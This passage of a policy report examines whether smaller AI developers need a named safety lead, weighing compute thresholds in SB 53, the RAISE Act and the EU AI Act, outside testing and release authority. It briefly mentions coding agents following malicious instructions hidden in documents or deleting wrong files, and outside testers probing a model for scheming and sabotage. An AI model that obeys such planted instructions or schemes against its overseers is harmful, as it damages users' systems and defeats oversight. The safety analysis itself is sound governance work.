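This practice works well against data leaks. A bank that uses a coding model on someone else's servers has to send out its source code, which may contain passwords or reveal weak points in its systems. If the model runs on the bank's own machines, the code never has to leave, so the bank doesn't have to worry about the supplier storing it, training on it or losing it to hackers.

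Running a model in a different place doesn't change what it can do. If a model can write software to attack a computer network, a dishonest employee could ask it to do so from inside a bank. An agent can also delete the wrong files, or follow malicious instructions hidden in a document it reads. Laguna S 2.1, Poolside's coding model, can work unattended for hours, so a mistake could go unnoticed for a long time. The perimeter limits some of the damage because the customer can block the agent from connecting to the outside world, but the most valuable systems are usually inside the perimeter.

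More privacy also means less monitoring by Poolside. If the company can't see what a customer's model is doing, it can't spot misuse and cut the customer off, so the customer has to do the monitoring. The perimeter offers even less protection when someone runs the compressed version of Laguna on a desktop, where there may be no security team.

The model card for Laguna S 2.1 and the model's licence are the first places to check for who handles safety at Poolside. Finding a head of security would not answer the question, because that job usually involves protecting the company's systems from intruders, not testing what its models can do. Any name from before August 2026 would also need rechecking, because Nvidia offered jobs to many of Poolside's staff that month. The safety of whatever Nvidia builds with the software it licensed will depend on Nvidia's own staff.

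### Adept

Adept faced a version of the supervision problem before most of the industry. Its early model ACT-1 acted directly in the user's software, so a misunderstanding could change a customer's records instead of just producing a bad answer. The simplest safeguard is to have the user approve each step, but that saves the user little time. The search did not cover David Luan's statements about keeping people in charge of such agents, or any safety policies and posts at Adept before 2024.

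The June 2024 licence-and-hire deal with Amazon shows how fragile a small company's safety arrangements can be. Since Amazon didn't buy the company, Adept remained responsible for any promises it had made to its customers. But a promise to test each new model is worth little if the people who knew how to test it have left. Amazon also had no duty to follow Adept's safety policies when it used Adept's technology, unless the licence required it.

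Luan has since left Amazon as well. Anyone asking what Adept promised about its agents would now have to go to Zach Brock, its last known chief executive, if he is still at Adept.

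## Does a smaller developer need a named safety lead?

The best argument against creating the post is that most small developers' models add little danger, because anyone who wants help with a cyberattack can use a stronger model. California's legislature accepted a version of this argument in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most powerful AI models. In the law's text, the legislature states its wish to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA database of AI laws, 2025).

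A dedicated post is also expensive, since one full-time safety lead would be about a twentieth of the staff at a company of Adept's size. In a team that small, the people who train a model already know how it behaves, and they can test it together and let anyone object to a release. A title can do harm if customers see a "head of safety" on the website and wrongly assume the person can block a launch.

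When a team shares responsibility for safety, no one person has to make sure the work is done. In the last week before a launch, everyone wants to ship, and each engineer can assume that someone else ran the biological weapons tests. If one person has to sign off, that person is responsible for any missing test. A named lead also helps outsiders, because a researcher who discovers that a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent needs to reach someone who can act that day. SB 53 requires only that the developers it covers publish a way to contact them, which could be a web form.

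Mistakes are more serious with open weights because nobody can recall a bad release. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 after outside testers found that it encouraged self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b.

Some of the most promising safeguards for open models also have to come early. Developers can try leaving dangerous material out of the training data, since users can't easily restore knowledge that a model never learned. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% of the model's training compute, although it also removed many harmless documents. Another team tried filtering with gpt-oss and found it ineffective. Developers have to decide whether to filter at the start of training, so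 a safety lead who first sees the model during its final tests is too late to influence that decision.

Much of the case against naming a safety lead applies only to a full-time hire. A founder or senior engineer could take on the duty alongside other work, and putting a name on the website costs almost nothing. The objections that are harder to answer are that a small company's model may not be dangerous enough to need one, that documents or outside testers could do the same job, and that the person named may have no power.

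### Does size track danger?

Lawmakers use a model's size as a stand-in for danger because they can measure size before anyone has tested the model. SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, in what an analysis for the California State Assembly calls a "high-level transparency report".

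A developer that also had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year must publish a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments. Only these large developers face SB 53's fines of up to $1 million per violation. Their frameworks must describe "internal governance practices", but the law doesn't require anyone to name a safety lead.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An amendment in March 2026 gave it the same two thresholds as SB 53, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. The earlier version would also have required them to "designate senior personnel responsible for ensuring compliance", as National Law Review reported. Wiley Rein's summary of the final law lists no such duty, though it does list a requirement for large, privately held developers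 to identify everyone who owns at least 5% of the company.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The search did not cover the text of the law, so it is unclear what the exact thresholds are or whether the law requires a designated person.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. Open models get no exemption if they pose systemic risk, and a developer based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there. The representative deals with regulators and keeps documents for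 them, which is not a safety lead's job.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring a safety lead. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, signatories must assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company, and at least one member of the management body must support and monitor the work. The people responsible should get enough staff, money, computing power and information. Someone else, such as a head of internal audit, has to check that the process works. None of the measures in the summary requires the company to publish these people's names.

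Reflection's Beam is the most likely model among the five companies to cross one of these lines. A rough formula for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the coding start-up Magic explains where the 6 comes from. For each token, the model's prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, and learning from the result takes about twice as many operations as the prediction.

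Beam has 23 billion active parameters, so training it takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token. Training would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations at about 72 trillion tokens, and 10^26 operations at about 725 trillion. According to Turing Post, Reflection has not released Beam's complete pre-training data, and a short search found no published token count or compute figure. Magic lists 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model. If Reflection used the same number, Beam's pre-training took about 4.6 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU threshold.

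Reinforcement learning probably took more computation. Marshall reports that Reflection used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips over four weeks. If all of them ran throughout and each can perform 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, they would have performed about 6.4 × 10^25 operations at full speed. Real runs are much slower, partly because the chips wait for practice tasks to finish. The total would be about 1.3 × 10^25 at 20% of full speed and 6.4 × 10^24 at 10%.

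Adding the two stages gives 1.1 to 1.7 × 10^25 operations, so Beam is probably just over the EU threshold and far below the American one. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which might put Beam under the EU threshold. Regulators might also put it under by deciding not to count the text that Beam generated while practising. The estimate would have to be wrong by much more for Beam to exceed the American threshold of 10^26.

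Reflection's next model may bring it under SB 53. FutureSearch cites a report that a larger version is due in early 2027, and the law applies as soon as a developer starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Reflection is unlikely to have the $500 million in revenue that would make it a large developer, since its hosted service was still free in October. But SB 53 counts the revenue of any company that controls the developer. If Nvidia bought Reflection, as the two were reportedly discussing in October, Reflection would become a large developer as soon as it met the compute threshold.

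The other four companies appear to be well below every threshold. Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 and Essential AI's Rnj-1 each use about 8 billion parameters per token, so each would need over 200 trillion tokens of pre-training to reach even the EU threshold. Neither Imbue nor Adept appears to have released a large model since 2024.

| Law | Main threshold | Which of the five it could reach | Does it require a designated person? |
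|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Reflection AI, with a larger model | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Reflection AI, with a larger model | None in Wiley Rein's summary |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers; exact test unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, or a decision by the Commission | Reflection AI, probably with Beam | An EU representative; Code signatories also assign a manager |

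Compute thresholds matter less if compute is a poor guide to danger, and Magic's results suggest that it is becoming one. Magic describes itself as probably the smallest team in the world training trillion-parameter models. It trained a model for around $500,000 that matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model at predicting text, with about a fiftieth of the compute. A model it then trained for about $4 million beat every open base model that Magic tested. Training that model took 1.6 × 10^24 operations, about a sixth of the EU threshold and a sixtieth of California's.

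A model that predicts text well isn't necessarily dangerous, and Magic's model still trailed the leaders. After a short round of reinforcement learning, it solved 72% of a set of competition maths problems, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But a small team can now do for a few million dollars what recently took a much larger budget, and a law with a threshold based on the number of computing operations won't account for that change. California's legislature anticipated this in SB 53, which includes a finding that smaller companies' models may in future pose "significant catastrophic risk" and that the state might then need another law.

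Size is still a reasonable guide to where a new danger will appear first, but a company should not use it as a reason to avoid checking whether its own model is dangerous.

### Can documents or outside testers do the job?

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks for severe risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies* of the companies that have published one and the signatories that have not. None of the five companies is on the December 2025 copy of the list, but that copy predates Reflection's framework, and Reflection was only two months old at the time of the summit. The search did not cover the signatories of the EU Code, so it is unclear whether any of the five has signed it.

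Magic's AGI Readiness Policy puts it on METR's list alongside Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Magic plans to add conditions for releasing a model and safety requirements during reinforcement learning. It has yet to release the models it described in September, so this is the right time to write its release rules. Magic's example makes it hard for a company to claim that it is too small to write a policy.

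METR has also written a template for developers behind the frontier, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, but stresses that the draft is only illustrative. The developer first runs inexpensive existing tests of general ability and of skills relevant to weapons, hacking and AI research. If the model scores well below the leading models of early 2024 and hasn't been specially trained on biological data, the developer can treat it as posing no catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the developer runs much more demanding tests and repeats them at least every six months, and whenever a new model uses four times the effective compute of the last one tested.

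The template sensibly allows a shared duty while a model is weak, but requires a named person once it is more capable. A "role/team" can run the less demanding tests, publish the scores and warn the chief executive when a model is getting close to a threshold. For the demanding tests, the developer names "a specific person" with primary responsibility for making sure they happen and that the safeguards keep up. Beam is almost certainly capable enough to need a named person, since it scores about level with a 2026 model that trails the best by months. Essential AI would have to run the tests on Rnj-1 to find out whether it needs one too.

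Outside testers can take on much of the technical work. Before releasing its open-weight model Inkling, Thinking Machines gave early access to four organisations. FAR.AI tested whether the model helped with weapons and hacking, Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, Scale AI tried to make it break its rules, and Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users. Thinking Machines also retrained the model to see how dangerous someone could make it, which is the right test for an open-weight model because anyone can retrain it.

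Thinking Machines then asked whether Inkling would add much risk beyond that of existing open models, and concluded that it probably would not. It didn't treat this as enough on its own, so it also considered whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. For more capable models, it favours releasing in stages, for example through a monitored service first, and opening the weights only when the evidence supports it.

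That approach leaves more for someone inside the company to decide. FAR.AI can report that a model is good at hacking, but Thinking Machines has to judge how much extra risk is acceptable and whether to go ahead with the next stage. A small developer that pays for outside tests still has to make these decisions itself.

Published documents are no substitute for safety staff. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found a safety framework at xAI but no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, told the institute that it had 20 to 30 technical safety staff, but it had published no framework. The index gave xAI an F overall and Z.ai a D-minus, so neither a framework nor staff alone was enough for a good grade.

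### Does the post come with any power?

Even the biggest developers are often vague about who can stop a release. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of their late-2025 policies, Anthropic had the clearest arrangement. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the safety policy, made the decision together before it went to the board. At Meta, a "leadership team" decided, but it was unclear who was on it. xAI's framework didn't define how the company made such decisions.

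OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that recommends whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. The company's leadership can reject the recommendation, but a board committee can reverse that decision. In July 2026 the index recommended that OpenAI remove the leadership's power to override the group. It also found it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could halt a release without top executives' agreement.

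Safety staff also depend on the company for their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

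At a company of twenty people, a founder who serves as safety lead can usually stop a release but has also promised investors a model. An employee in the job hasn't made that promise but usually can't stop a release, whatever their title. Anthropic's requirement that two people decide is a good compromise, and a small company could copy it far more easily than it could copy Anthropic's safety teams. It would only need a written rule that no model ships without two signatures, and a named person to give the second.

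SB 53 protects some safety staff from retaliation, but only at companies above the 10^26 threshold. It covers employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks who have good reason to report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general. A safety lead at Essential AI would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.
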